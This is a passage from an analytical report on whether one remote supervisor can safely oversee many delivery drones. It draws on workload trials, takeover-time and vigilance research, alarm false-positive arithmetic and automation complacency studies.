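The full model also included the crewed-aircraft encounters, the weather change and the questions the pilots had to answer. It predicted an average workload of 78 for the smaller fleets and 92 for the larger one, both well into overload. The measured values were about a third of those. Adams and colleagues attribute the gap to the program's limits and the lack of good workload models for this kind of job. The trial therefore shows that workload stayed flat but gives little support to the logarithmic curve, whose predictions were far too high. The curve also doesn't give a maximum fleet size by itself. At 60,000 aircraft, it puts monitoring workload at only six and a half times that of a single drone.

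### How much weight the result can bear

Adams and colleagues conclude that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that more aircraft harm a pilot's performance. For routine deliveries by reliable drones, they have a good case that the number of aircraft alone is a poor guide to how well a pilot will perform. The participants were professionals using software they knew, and the sensor data, the pilots' own ratings and the awareness scores were consistent with one another.

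Other work from Oregon State supports the view that workload depends more on the task than on the number of aircraft. Giolando, Bhagat Smith and Burgess modelled the supervision of a large delivery fleet over a city and found that the number of aircraft had a small effect on workload, while other visual and mental demands explained the changes they saw. According to Aptima's summary of the July 2025 meeting on multi-aircraft operations, Adams said that the need to communicate drove workload in swarm operations more than the number of aircraft did. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes a simulated wildfire in which a supervisor has only four aircraft but must also answer radio instructions from the person coordinating the air operation. Supervising those four could well be harder than supervising 76 aircraft delivering parcels.

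The trial is a weak basis for a general claim, though, because it had only six pilots. Adams and colleagues calculated in advance that six would give them an 89 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but that calculation applies to average differences between conditions, not to rare failures, such as one pilot in a hundred overlooking something serious. Wing, which provided the pilots and the simulator, also has a commercial interest in high ratios of aircraft to pilots.

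The order of the sessions is a bigger problem. Every pilot had the larger fleet in the second session, after an hour of practice with the same kinds of event. Many said the start of the first session felt like more work because they did not know what to expect. This practice could have cancelled out any extra load from the larger fleet, and there is no way to tell from the study's design whether it did. The larger fleet also varied in size for reasons the team could not find, averaging 90 aircraft in the first week of the study and 62 in the second.

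The weather change was the only event that required the pilots to act. Wing's pilots can pause departures or order a drone to land immediately, but the researchers left out "land now" decisions because they are very rare and would have made the results more variable. That was sensible for a baseline study, though it excluded the decision that matters most when a single aircraft is in trouble.

In the first session, with the smaller fleets, the researchers asked their first question about the system's status a little over two minutes after the new weather report appeared. Four of the six pilots still had not responded to the change. Three of those four also answered the next question incorrectly, three and a half minutes later. The pilots did much better in the second session.

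Adams and colleagues attribute the improvement to learning and say that the briefings affected the weather results. The first two pilots had not been told when to expect a new report, but later pilots had. This difference can explain at most two of the four cases. The display may also have contributed. The researchers could not alter the live weather tools that Wing's pilots normally use, so they showed a coded text report on a slide. In the first session, the sign of trouble was a change in wind speed from 12 to 22 knots, which the live tools may make easier to spot. Even so, the pilots missed it for minutes at a time while their measured workload was well within the normal range.

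The overall awareness scores don't show this, because most of the questions were easy to get right. In a quiet block, any aircraft on the display counted as a correct answer to the first question, and "no" was correct for the other two, which were about the future. "No" was also correct for those two during the crewed-aircraft encounters. A pilot who noticed none of the staged events could have named any aircraft, answered "no" to everything else and still scored at least 14 out of 18, or 78 percent. In the weather block of the first session, the six pilots got seven of their 12 answers about the future wrong.

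Adams and colleagues planned a second phase to vary factors they expect to affect performance, such as the area's size and geography and how densely the drones fill it. Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) measured awareness more directly in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*. They timed how quickly pilots looked to the right place when asked where their aircraft were, and documented several kinds of degraded awareness as they gave pilots more drones to control.

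### Low workload and missed events

Workload measures are good at detecting when a supervisor has too much to do but much worse at detecting when she has missed something, because she puts no effort into a problem she does not know about.

In the block with two crewed aircraft, the model predicted the highest workload of the session, yet the measured workload was among the lowest. Awareness fell in the same block, as Adams later told the July 2025 meeting, but an operator who monitored only workload would have seen nothing wrong. One pilot failed to identify the approaching aircraft in both sessions. That pilot may have been working hard and made a mistake, or may not have been looking; the averages don't show which.

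The trial also kept its pilots unusually busy, with three blocks of staged events every hour. In the illustrative fleet, events are so rare that boredom becomes a separate problem. If the supervisor missed all six events in a year, her recorded workload would be slightly lower than if she had handled them.

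## Whether the supervisor can take over in time

A supervisor who notices a problem still has to act before it is too late. Takeover latency is the time from the start of the problem until her command takes effect on the aircraft. The time budget is the time from the start of the problem until the last moment a command can prevent harm. She can prevent harm only if the latency is shorter than the budget.

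### From the problem to the command

Suppose a light aircraft strays towards one of the 20 drones in the illustrative fleet. Before the drone turns away on the supervisor's command, nine things have to happen:

1. The drone's sensors or the traffic service detect the intruder.
2. The software classifies it as a threat and raises an alert.
3. The supervisor shifts her gaze to the alert.
4. She identifies which of the 20 aircraft it concerns and brings that one up on her display.
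5. She works out what is wrong.
6. She decides what to do.
7. She enters the command.
8. The command travels over the link.
9. The drone starts to carry it out.

The drone then needs time to fly clear, which shortens the time budget.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of research on automated cars, defines the takeover buffer as the time budget minus the takeover time. If the buffer is negative, the person takes over too late. The takeover can still fail when the buffer is positive, because people in a hurry make poor choices. Drivers with little time, for example, tend to respond quickly but overreact.

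Most experiments time only the middle of this sequence. Driving researchers usually measure from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake. The NASA experiment described next measures from the alert to the moment the pilot sends a command. Detection before the alert, link delay and the aircraft's response add to the published times.

### Remote pilots avoiding other traffic

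Monk, Rorie and colleagues measured how quickly remote pilots respond when another aircraft comes too close in *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. The participants were active-duty pilots of uncrewed aircraft, mostly with military experience. Each flew one, three and five simulated MQ-9 Reapers, which are large military drones, in separate 40-minute sessions. The order varied between pilots, so practice could not systematically favour the larger fleet, as it may have done in the trial with Wing's pilots.

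Each session included six conflicts with other traffic. A yellow alert came about 55 seconds before the aircraft would lose the required separation, and a red one about 25 seconds before. Losing separation means coming closer than a safety threshold, not colliding. Pilots also had to send their aircraft to circle over a series of targets and coordinate course changes with an air traffic controller. The map showed conflicts for only one of their aircraft at a time, so when an alert concerned another aircraft, they first had to switch the display.

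| Average time from alert to first avoiding command | 1 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conflicts | 12.1 s | 15.0 s | 15.2 s |
| One conflict, aircraft already on display | 12.7 s | 12.2 s | 12.4 s |
| One conflict, another aircraft | – | 14.3 s | 15.5 s |
| Two conflicts at once, aircraft on display | – | 17.2 s | 17.0 s |
| Two conflicts at once, another aircraft | – | 30.5 s | 28.1 s |

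When only one aircraft was in conflict, the number of aircraft had no statistically significant effect. When two were in conflict at once, the second waited almost half a minute. Pilots usually finished dealing with the first before turning to the second, and some did not know about the second until its alert went from yellow to red.

*Multi-UAS HITL* (Rorie, Monk and colleagues, 2018), a set of slides on the same "human in the loop" (HITL) experiment, shows where pilots with more aircraft lose time. Pilots took five seconds to make a first response with one aircraft, and about nine seconds with five if the aircraft in conflict was not the one on display. Sending the command then took another six or seven seconds in both cases, so the extra delay came from noticing the alert and finding the right aircraft. Many pilots asked for a display that switches to that aircraft automatically, which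 might remove some of the delay.

The pilots kept the required separation in 262 of 265 conflicts. In two of the three failures, the pilot had returned to the original course too soon. The third resulted from a late response in a session with five aircraft. This is a good result, though one late response in 89 conflicts with five aircraft is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent. The alerts also left plenty of time. A pilot who takes 30 seconds to respond succeeds if the alert comes 55 seconds ahead, but would fail if it came only 25 seconds ahead.

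Pilots were much slower when no alert prompted them. They were supposed to move each aircraft on after it had circled a target for four or five minutes. On average, they were 16 seconds late with one aircraft, 76 seconds late with three, and more than three and a half minutes late with five. These delays posed no danger, but they indicate how long a problem might last if the software raised no alert.

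### The slow responses decide

An average response time can hide how often a supervisor responds too late. Suppose the time budget is 25 seconds, and two supervisors both take 15 seconds on average. The first is consistent, with a standard deviation of three seconds. The second is usually faster but occasionally very slow, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds. If their times follow a log-normal distribution, a common model for response times that are occasionally very slow, the first supervisor is too late about once in 250 events and the second about once in eight.

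Research on driving confirms that this tail of slow responses exists. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation. Conditions with a longer average takeover time also had a wider spread (the correlation between the average and the standard deviation was 0.82). Anything that slows the typical response is therefore likely to make the slowest responses even slower. Zhang and colleagues point out that the outliers determine the risk of a collision, and that their averages cannot be used to determine how much time is safe.

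The published averages also leave out some of the worst cases. Drivers who never reacted are not counted in an average reaction time, so Zhang and colleagues warn that the reported averages are too low. In the NASA experiment, Rorie and colleagues excluded one of the 16 pilots from the analysis, whose response times and rate of lost separation were both extreme outliers. This is defensible when comparing one, three and five aircraft, because a single unusual person can distort the result. But that pilot may be the most informative of the 16 for a regulator who wants to know how often supervisors respond too late.

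### What drivers can show about supervisors

Across the driving studies, which cover 4,556 participants, the average takeover time was 2.7 seconds, far shorter than in the NASA experiment. Averages under particular conditions ranged from 0.7 to 19.8 seconds. Nearly all the studies used simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of about 1.1 seconds for real cars, based on 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers.

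These times are weak evidence of how fast a remote supervisor can respond. A driver sits in the only vehicle that could need help, sees the road directly and responds with familiar actions, steering or braking. A supervisor first has to find out which aircraft is in trouble, and her command then has to cross a radio or network link. She may be faster in one respect, because she doesn't have to put her hands and feet back on the controls or steer manually, and pressing a "return home" button could take less time than the manoeuvres that NASA's pilots had to plan.

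Some findings about drivers probably apply to supervisors too. Drivers took over about 1.4 seconds sooner when the request included a sound or a vibration than when it was only visual. They were also about a second faster on their second takeover in an experiment. Most laboratory studies repeat the task, so their averages partly reflect practice. A supervisor in the illustrative fleet deals with six events a year and may never have seen the type she is facing.

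People sometimes respond slowly even when they could respond faster. Drivers took about 1.4 seconds longer when they had a large time budget than when they had a small one. The 19.8-second average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so participants had little reason to hurry. NASA's pilots took 18 seconds to respond to yellow alerts and 10 to red ones, partly because they were supposed to ask the controller before responding to a yellow alert. A supervisor who responds slowly to a distant storm may therefore still act quickly to avoid a collision.

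### Out of the loop

The NASA pilots were busy for the whole 40 minutes. A supervisor who has watched a fleet fly itself for weeks starts from a worse position, because she may have lost track of what the system is doing. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people work on a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or make decisions. They varied how much control people kept over those decisions. When the expert system failed and people had to decide for themselves, those with lower situation awareness took longer.

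The amount of control people kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely reason was the change from active to passive processing. Someone watching a machine make a decision can follow the result without working out why one option is better than another, which they would have to do if they were deciding themselves. When the machine fails, the observer must first understand the situation, which adds time to the diagnosis and decision steps.

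A later experiment by Endsley and David Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), found a related effect in 30 people doing a changing control task. People recovered less well after the automation failed if it had been carrying out the task for them.

Neither experiment involved drones, and neither shows how many seconds to add to NASA's times. But the mechanism closely fits the supervisor's job, because under management by exception she neither chooses the routes nor flies them. An operator could keep her more involved by, for example, having her approve each route, but approving routes for 20 aircraft would take up the attention she needs to supervise that many.

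### Evidence from remotely supervised vessels

Shipping companies want one person on shore to supervise several automated vessels, a problem similar to a drone operator's. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites the first experiments on highly automated inland vessels, which suggest that takeovers take more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. For merchant ships, it cites a survey-based study, *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), in which regaining awareness and responding could take minutes.

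Erik Veitch and colleagues directly tested the effect of the number of vessels in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (2024). Their 32 participants, some navigators and some video gamers, passively watched one or three simulated vessels for five or 30 minutes. They then had to intervene twice, with either 20 or 60 seconds to do so. The automation detected the first problem and handed over control, but the participants had to detect the second problem themselves. According to Christensen and colleagues, people performed worse with three vessels than with one, and having only 20 seconds noticeably affected how takeovers turned out.

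This result seems to contradict NASA's finding that five aircraft were nearly as manageable as one, but the two are compatible if the number of vehicles matters less than how much the person has to work out once something goes wrong. The vessel participants had been watching passively, while NASA's pilots were already active and had alerts for every conflict.

The merchant-ship times are too long to apply to drones because they include walking to the control position, while a drone supervisor is already at her desk, and because a large ship changes course slowly. The inland-vessel result is closer to her situation, since the person must work out what is happening before acting, but a boat that drifts for 20 seconds is usually in less danger than a drone that is losing height. In their review of the maritime literature, Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration of one person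 reliably supervising several vessels under realistic conditions.

### How much time an emergency leaves

Time budgets are easier to estimate than human response times, because they depend mainly on height, speed and distance.

If a drone loses all lift, the time it takes to fall from height h, ignoring air resistance, is

t = √(2h / g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. From 120 metres, roughly the height limit for small drones in many countries, the fall takes about five seconds. From 30 metres it takes two and a half. Air resistance helps a little. A drone that cannot fall faster than 20 metres a second would take a little over seven seconds from 120 metres. The time budget is shorter than the fall, because a parachute needs some height to open and slow the aircraft. If it needs 30 metres, the command has to take effect within about four seconds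 in the case without air resistance.

A conflict with another aircraft usually leaves the supervisor more time. If a drone and a light aircraft are three kilometres apart and closing at 75 metres a second, they meet in 40 seconds. If the drone needs 15 seconds to descend out of the way, the time budget is 25 seconds. A supervisor who performed like NASA's pilots with five aircraft would take about 15 seconds on average to deal with a single conflict, leaving 10 seconds for detection, link delay and a slower-than-average response. If two of her drones were in conflict at once, she would take about 28 seconds to send a command to the second, which is too late.

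Battery and weather problems often leave the supervisor minutes to act. If a drone has 10 minutes of power left and is six minutes from a landing site, the supervisor has four minutes to send it there. If a storm is 20 minutes away and the flight home takes eight, the supervisor has 12 minutes to recall the fleet. At 30 seconds per aircraft, recalling 20 aircraft takes 10 minutes. With 100 aircraft, only the first 24 would get the command in time, unless a single command can recall them all.

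| Emergency | Time budget in these examples | Who can act in time |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss of lift at 120 metres | About 4 seconds | Automation only |
| Intruder detected at 3 kilometres | 25 seconds | Automation, or perhaps a ready human with no other conflict |
| Low battery | 4 minutes | Automation, or a supervisor of many aircraft |
| Approaching storm | 12 minutes | Automation, or a supervisor of many aircraft if she can recall them quickly enough |

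People can react in less than five seconds, so one could object to the first row. In one driving study in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, participants took an average of 0.9 seconds when they only had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign. A supervisor watching one drone with her finger on the parachute button could perhaps react as quickly, but only if she didn't stop to diagnose or decide. Software can monitor the drone continuously and press the button sooner. Her presence is useful when a problem calls for judgement, which takes longer.

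The same type of emergency can belong in different places in the table, depending on how much time it leaves. If the drone's sensors pick up the intruder at two kilometres instead of three, the time budget shrinks from 25 seconds to less than 12, and even a quick supervisor would probably be too late. A battery that fails suddenly may leave only seconds. A problem that would have left four minutes leaves only one if the alert comes three minutes late. An operator that wants to know what its supervisors can do should therefore sort its incident records by how much time was left when the alert appeared and how many other aircraft needed help at that moment.

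### Buying time for the supervisor

Engineers can lengthen the time budget by alerting the supervisor earlier. Zhang and colleagues recommend sensors that look further ahead, and the yellow alert in the NASA experiment also gave early warning. But Liang and colleagues cite driving studies in which safety improved little once the time budget passed a certain length, and they warn that people may mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm. For drones, earlier traffic alerts would also flag more aircraft that were never going to come close.

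Driving research has no standard takeover time. Researchers often allow drivers seven seconds to take over, but the study that popularized that figure found low situation awareness at seven seconds. Liang and colleagues compiled recommendations from 11 studies, ranging from five to 15 seconds, and argue that a system should adapt the time it allows to the driver and the situation.

The other way is to keep the vehicle safe while the person catches up. Christensen and colleagues built a system that does this for a small harbour vessel. When a monitor detects something unusual in the camera picture, an AI model that interprets images and text either chooses a cautious manoeuvre from a set that stays on open water or holds the vessel in place. The operator can override it with a joystick at any time. The fastest models responded in under 10 seconds and retained most of the slower models' understanding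 of the scene. The team tested the system on 40 harbour scenes and in a live run, but with only one vessel at a time, so the tests don't show whether it would let one person supervise more vessels.

Many drones can also give a supervisor more time by hovering or circling. If a drone has eight minutes of power left and is three minutes from home, it can wait up to five minutes for an answer about a blocked landing site. That is long enough for a supervisor of 20 aircraft to finish another task, look at the site and choose an alternative. Hovering does not help a drone that can no longer stay airborne, and it may not help when another aircraft is flying straight at the drone.

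### When the automation handles the fast cases

Operators can reply that nobody expects the supervisor to handle a failed motor, because automation handles the failures that need a fast response. That may make the flight safe, but she then has no part in the outcome, as in the earlier example of a motor that fails above a street.

If a parachute does not open automatically, the supervisor has no time to correct the failure. An operator that lists her as a backup is therefore counting a protection that does not exist. The evidence that these flights are safe has to come from tests of the automation.

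The division of work is harder to defend when the automation tries to resolve a conflict first and hands over only if it fails. Suppose the drone's avoidance software spends 15 of the 25 seconds looking for a safe path before it alerts the supervisor. She then has 10 seconds, less than NASA's pilots needed on average for a conflict even when they controlled only one aircraft. If she was ready, she might have resolved the conflict in 25 seconds, but she probably can't in 10. Alerting her at the start would give her the full 25 seconds, but she would also receive many alerts for conflicts that the software resolves without her.

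She can still act after a failure that happens too fast for her to prevent. If a motor breaks up over a street, she can call the emergency services and ground the other 19 aircraft in case their motors have the same defect. She has minutes to decide whether to ground them, and doing so could prevent a second crash.

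## Whether the supervisor notices rare failures

In its experiment, NASA measured most of the pilots' response times from an alert they were expecting. A remote supervisor may wait weeks for an event, and if the software raises no alert, she has to notice the problem herself. Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied how well people watch for rare signals.

### The clock test

British aircrews used radar to hunt German submarines over the Bay of Biscay, and an observer watched the screen for small blips throughout a long flight. The observers were well trained and motivated, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council review, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

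In Mackworth's clock test (1948), people watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Later experiments found the same pattern with many other tasks. As a watch goes on, people detect fewer rare signals or take longer to detect them, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

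*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that a half-hour break or a phone call reduced or removed the decline in vigilance, as did telling people how well they were doing, but that urging them to pay attention had no effect.

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008), in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, drew on studies of mental workload, brain activity and stress to argue that monitoring is demanding. On their account, the decline occurs because holding attention on a display gradually uses up a person's limited mental resources. Psychologists had long regarded monitoring as easy and blamed the decline on too little stimulation. The two explanations suggest different remedies, since extra tasks might help a bored supervisor but could make things worse for a mentally exhausted one.

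### Sensitivity and threshold

A supervisor may miss a fault because she cannot tell it from normal flight, or because she sees something odd and decides it is not worth reporting. Signal detection theory separates these two causes.

Suppose each look at an aircraft gives her an impression of how abnormal it seems. Her impressions of healthy aircraft vary around one average, and her impressions of faulty aircraft vary around a higher one. Her sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. She reports a fault whenever her impression exceeds a threshold k, measured from the healthy average. If the impressions follow normal distributions with equal spread, then

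hit rate = Φ(d′ − k)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−k)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If her threshold rises, hits and false alarms both fall. If her sensitivity falls and her threshold stays put, only the hits fall. Many researchers still report little more than hit rates, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* points out, and so cannot tell which has happened.

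Researchers disagree about whether lost sensitivity or a stricter threshold causes the decrement. In 1995 See and colleagues combined 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell over time in most of the conditions tested. Thomson and colleagues replied in 2016 that a stricter threshold can look like lost sensitivity. In an easy task, people raise almost no false alarms, so a stricter threshold can visibly reduce only the hits. Their volunteers had to pick out the names of four-legged animals. When the team added the names of other animals as tempting wrong answers and compared only these with the targets, the threshold still rose but the loss of sensitivity disappeared. Critics answered that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the earlier evidence.

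Another possible cause is lapses, when the person is not paying attention at all. In a reanalysis of a large study, described in *The vigilance decrement*, lapses accounted for what had looked like falling sensitivity.

The cause of a missed failure matters when designing a control room. A clearer display helps a supervisor who can't tell a fault from normal flight, but it does little for one who is looking at her phone and needs a sound or a vibration to alert her.

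### Why people miss rare faults

In a 1969 experiment, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds. The proportion of rows with one slightly larger disc ranged from 2 to 36 percent. When these rows were rarer, people found a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms, which indicates a stricter threshold for reporting one.

A stricter threshold can be perfectly rational. If a proportion p of looks show a fault, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

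k = d′/2 + (1/d′) ln[(1 − p)F / (pM)]

where F is the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Take a supervisor with good sensitivity (d′ = 3) who treats both errors as equally bad. If one look in 10 shows a fault, she should detect 78 percent of the faults. If one in 1,000 does, she should detect only 21 percent, though she can see just as well. If she treats a miss as 100 times worse than a false alarm, her detection rate returns to 77 percent, but she also reports about 12 healthy aircraft in every 1,000 looks. A company that questions every unnecessary recall is pushing her towards the 21 percent.

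Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 published studies suggested that participants at first overestimate how often targets appear, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. If supervisors learn the same way, a newcomer may report an odd flight more readily than a colleague with years of uneventful shifts.

In several experiments covered by *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who had trained with frequent signals later performed better even when signals were rare. This supports training supervisors in simulators with far more faults than they would meet at work.

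### Four hours with a simulated fleet

In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Mastracchio, Mary Cummings and colleagues at MIT (2013) came closer to the conditions of a supervisor's shift. They had people supervise simulated vehicles for four hours, with input needed only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) appears to describe the same experiment more fully. Each of 30 participants oversaw four vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and, with the participant's approval, destroyed hostile ones. Participants worked separately in one room, three at a time, with food, books, phones and internet access, while cameras recorded them.

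On average, they spent 34 percent of the time attending only to the display, 22 percent dividing their attention between the display and something else, and 44 percent distracted. Undivided attention fell over the first three hours and then levelled off.

The mission required less than 2 percent of the participants' time, but they spent about 11 percent on it because they ordered extra searches and revised plans without being asked. Those who did this more found targets faster, but the software tracked targets best when people left it alone. A bored supervisor of delivery drones might similarly interfere with flights that are going well.

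Distraction did not always lead to a poor score. The second-best participant was distracted for almost a third of the session but kept switching his attention back to the display, and he scored only 1 percent below the best. Mastracchio and colleagues concluded that people can manage boredom by switching attention efficiently. But this mission tolerated delay. A button blinked when the software needed a decision, and a vehicle could later find a target it had missed the first time. Someone who looks up every few minutes would do well in such a mission but would still miss a drone that needed help within 25 seconds.

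Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tried to encourage this switching with chimes in a follow-up study, *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*. Nine students each completed one four-hour session with the chimes and one without. The chimes did not improve their scores, and some students were confused when a chime prompted them to look at a display they were already watching. The most distracted student may have benefited, since his attention rose and fell with the number of chimes.

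The students in the follow-up were distracted only 12 percent of the time, although the work was about as light as before. Most were not prone to boredom, according to a questionnaire, which may explain part of the difference. They also watched less closely in their second session, and several said they knew the system by then and felt less need to monitor it. Working supervisors have hundreds of shifts in which to reach the same conclusion, so they may be distracted more than 12 percent of the time.

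### Two hours of checking the software

Wohleber and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, tested 131 students for two hours as they supervised four simulated military aircraft. The students had a task to do about twice a minute. In the harder of two image tasks, they had 20 seconds to check whether the software had correctly told enemy tanks from friendly ones. In the easier task, they had 30 seconds to check its count of green diamonds. The software was right 60 percent of the time for one group and 86.7 percent for the other.

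With the less reliable software, accuracy on the tank task held up fairly well for 45 minutes, declined over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes. The students may have made a final effort because they could see on the map that the aircraft were nearing the end of their routes. With the more reliable software, the decline was smaller and shorter. The diamond task showed no comparable decline in the second hour. Students left more images unopened in both tasks after the first 45 minutes.

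On the tank task, tired students accepted fewer of the software's suggestions, although Wohleber and colleagues had expected them to accept more. The team suspects that the students ignored the advice to save the effort of judging it. Ignoring advice was a poor strategy for the group whose software was right 86.7 percent of the time.

The result does not fit either explanation of the decrement neatly. Students rated their workload at about 36 out of 100, which is low for a task that is supposed to exhaust mental resources, and their performance declined even though they had something to do every 30 seconds. Wohleber and colleagues suggest that even this light work slowly drained the students' mental resources while their motivation also fell.

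These students checked a tank image about every two minutes and often had to correct the software, so their results are weak evidence of whether supervisors notice faults that appear once in hundreds of hours. Steady performance over time would not be reassuring either, because a supervisor who misses a third of all faults in both the first hour and the last shows no vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people monitored between six and 36 sources for several hours. Their performance hardly declined, but they missed signals throughout.

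### More practice and less attention

A supervisor in the illustrative fleet can expect six events a year with 20 aircraft. The numbers change in proportion to the fleet.

| Aircraft per supervisor | Expected events a year | Chance of a year without any | Attention available per aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 74% | 60 seconds a minute |
| 20 | 6 | 0.2% | 3 seconds a minute |
| 100 | 30 | Practically zero | 0.6 seconds a minute |

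A supervisor with more aircraft gets more practice with faults, which should help her recognise them and make her more willing to believe that one is real. She also has less attention for each aircraft. Which effect matters more depends largely on whether the software alerts her to faults.

If every fault triggers an alert, the larger fleet may make her better at responding, at least until faults start to overlap. Suppose instead that a fault shows on the display for 30 seconds without an alert, and that she looks at each aircraft in turn for three seconds. With 20 aircraft, a round takes a minute, so she has about a 50 percent chance of looking at the right one in time. With 100 aircraft, a round takes five minutes, and her chance is about 10 percent. If all the year's faults were like this, she would look at three of the six in the smaller fleet and three of the 30 in the larger one. She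 can look at only so many aircraft in a year, so the larger fleet would give her no extra practice, and she would miss 27 faults instead of three.

Even with alerts, 30 events a year is little practice. Classic vigilance experiments often presented about 30 signals an hour, 1,500 times as many as she would see in an hour on duty. If faults were divided equally among six types, she would see each type about five times a year with 100 aircraft and about once with 20. With 20 aircraft, she would have a 37 percent chance of going a year without seeing a particular type.

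### When most alerts are false

An alert can make up for inattention only if the supervisor takes it seriously. Suppose a monitoring program raises an alert in 99 percent of the flight hours that contain a fault and in 1 percent of those that don't. That sounds like a good detector. But only one flight hour in 5,000 contains a fault, so by Bayes' rule the probability that an alert is real is

P(fault | alert) = (0.99 × 0.0002) / (0.99 × 0.0002 + 0.01 × 0.9998) ≈ 0.02

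In a year with 20 aircraft, the program would raise about six true alerts and 300 false ones. The supervisor would get a false alert every five hours on duty and a true one every 250 hours. With 100 aircraft, 2 percent of alerts would still be true, but a false one would arrive every hour.

The supervisor would soon learn that most alerts are false, and she would sensibly look for confirmation before recalling an aircraft. That check takes part of the time budget. After enough false alerts, she may start dismissing them without checking. Heinrich, McAndrew and Pretty (2021), in *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operations Human-Computer Interaction Technologies*, describe this loss of response to a repeated stimulus, called habituation, as a risk in remote operations.

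They also describe the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. In the 11 minutes before it, 275 alarms were active, and 87 percent of them were high priority, although industry guidance recommends only 5 percent. The refinery was in a real emergency, so the case illustrates poor ranking more than false alarms, but both make it hard for operators to tell which alarm to act on.

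Making the detector more sensitive would hardly help, since it already catches 99 percent of faults. Cutting its false-alert rate to 0.1 percent would leave 30 false alerts a year and raise the share of alerts that are true to about 17 percent. The company could also require two detectors to agree. If each had the original error rates and their errors were independent, there would be only three false alerts a year, and about two-thirds of all alerts would be true. The pair would miss about 2 percent of faults instead of 1 percent. A strong gust might cause false alerts from both detectors, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

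### Dull experiments and dull jobs

Hancock (2013), in *In search of vigilance*, objects that psychologists partly create the vigilance decrement they study. Experimenters make people watch a dull display that they have no reason of their own to watch, and paying less attention is a sensible way to adapt. Hancock compares the decrement to a disease caused by medical treatment and holds the designers of such work responsible rather than the person watching.

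Some experiments support him. Wohleber and colleagues cite a study in which people watching for threats to an uncrewed aircraft detected fewer as a 32-minute task went on. In a follow-up, participants could click the mouse to destroy each threat they found, and the decline disappeared. Real monitoring jobs also often include breaks that laboratory tasks leave out.

Joel Warm and his colleagues had argued instead in 1996 that automation increasingly turns operators into monitors, however good the display is. Long waits are part of a remote supervisor's job. The students in the experiment by Wohleber and colleagues had several kinds of task, and their performance still declined, though later than it usually does in simpler experiments. Most of the Wing pilots overlooked a weather change in a session full of other events, so variety does not prevent every miss either. The problem was also first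 seen on wartime patrols rather than in a laboratory, although Hancock could answer that wartime radar screens were badly designed.

Accounts from modern operations also suggest that bored operators miss problems. Mkrtchyan and colleagues quote a pilot of the Predator military drone who described 90 percent of the work as "sheer boredom". They also cite the Northwest Airlines crew that flew 150 miles past Minneapolis in 2009, and a study of air traffic control in which planning misjudgements made up a larger share of errors when traffic was light. This evidence doesn't show how often bored operators miss problems, because nobody counted the dull shifts in which operators noticed every problem in time.

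In *On The Nature Of Vigilance* (2017), Hancock expects sustained attention to matter more as automation spreads. If he is right about why attention lapses, a company should change the job before it blames a supervisor for missing a fault. It could shorten her watches and give her more to act on. It could also tell her what she missed, since feedback helped in Mackworth's experiments. But if a fault causes no harm and triggers no alert, the company may never learn that she missed it. The company could insert some faults itself, called seeded faults, and tell her which of those she missed.

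## How reliable automation affects checking and skill

An alert supervisor may still miss a fault because the software has been right for so long that she no longer checks it. Psychologists use the term complacency for checking automation less than its possible failures warrant. She also gets little practice with failures when the software is reliable, so she may respond badly to the ones she does notice.

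### Failures the software misses

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence of this effect. In two experiments, 40 people worked on a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel, while software monitored the gauges for malfunctions. The software missed some, and participants had to catch those themselves.

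*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail an experiment of the same kind with 24 adults. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every 10 minutes. For half of the participants, the software's reliability was constant, and it caught either 14 or nine of the 16 each time. For the others, it switched between these two levels every 10 minutes. When the software missed a malfunction, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted. Participants knew that the software was imperfect, but they were told to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel.

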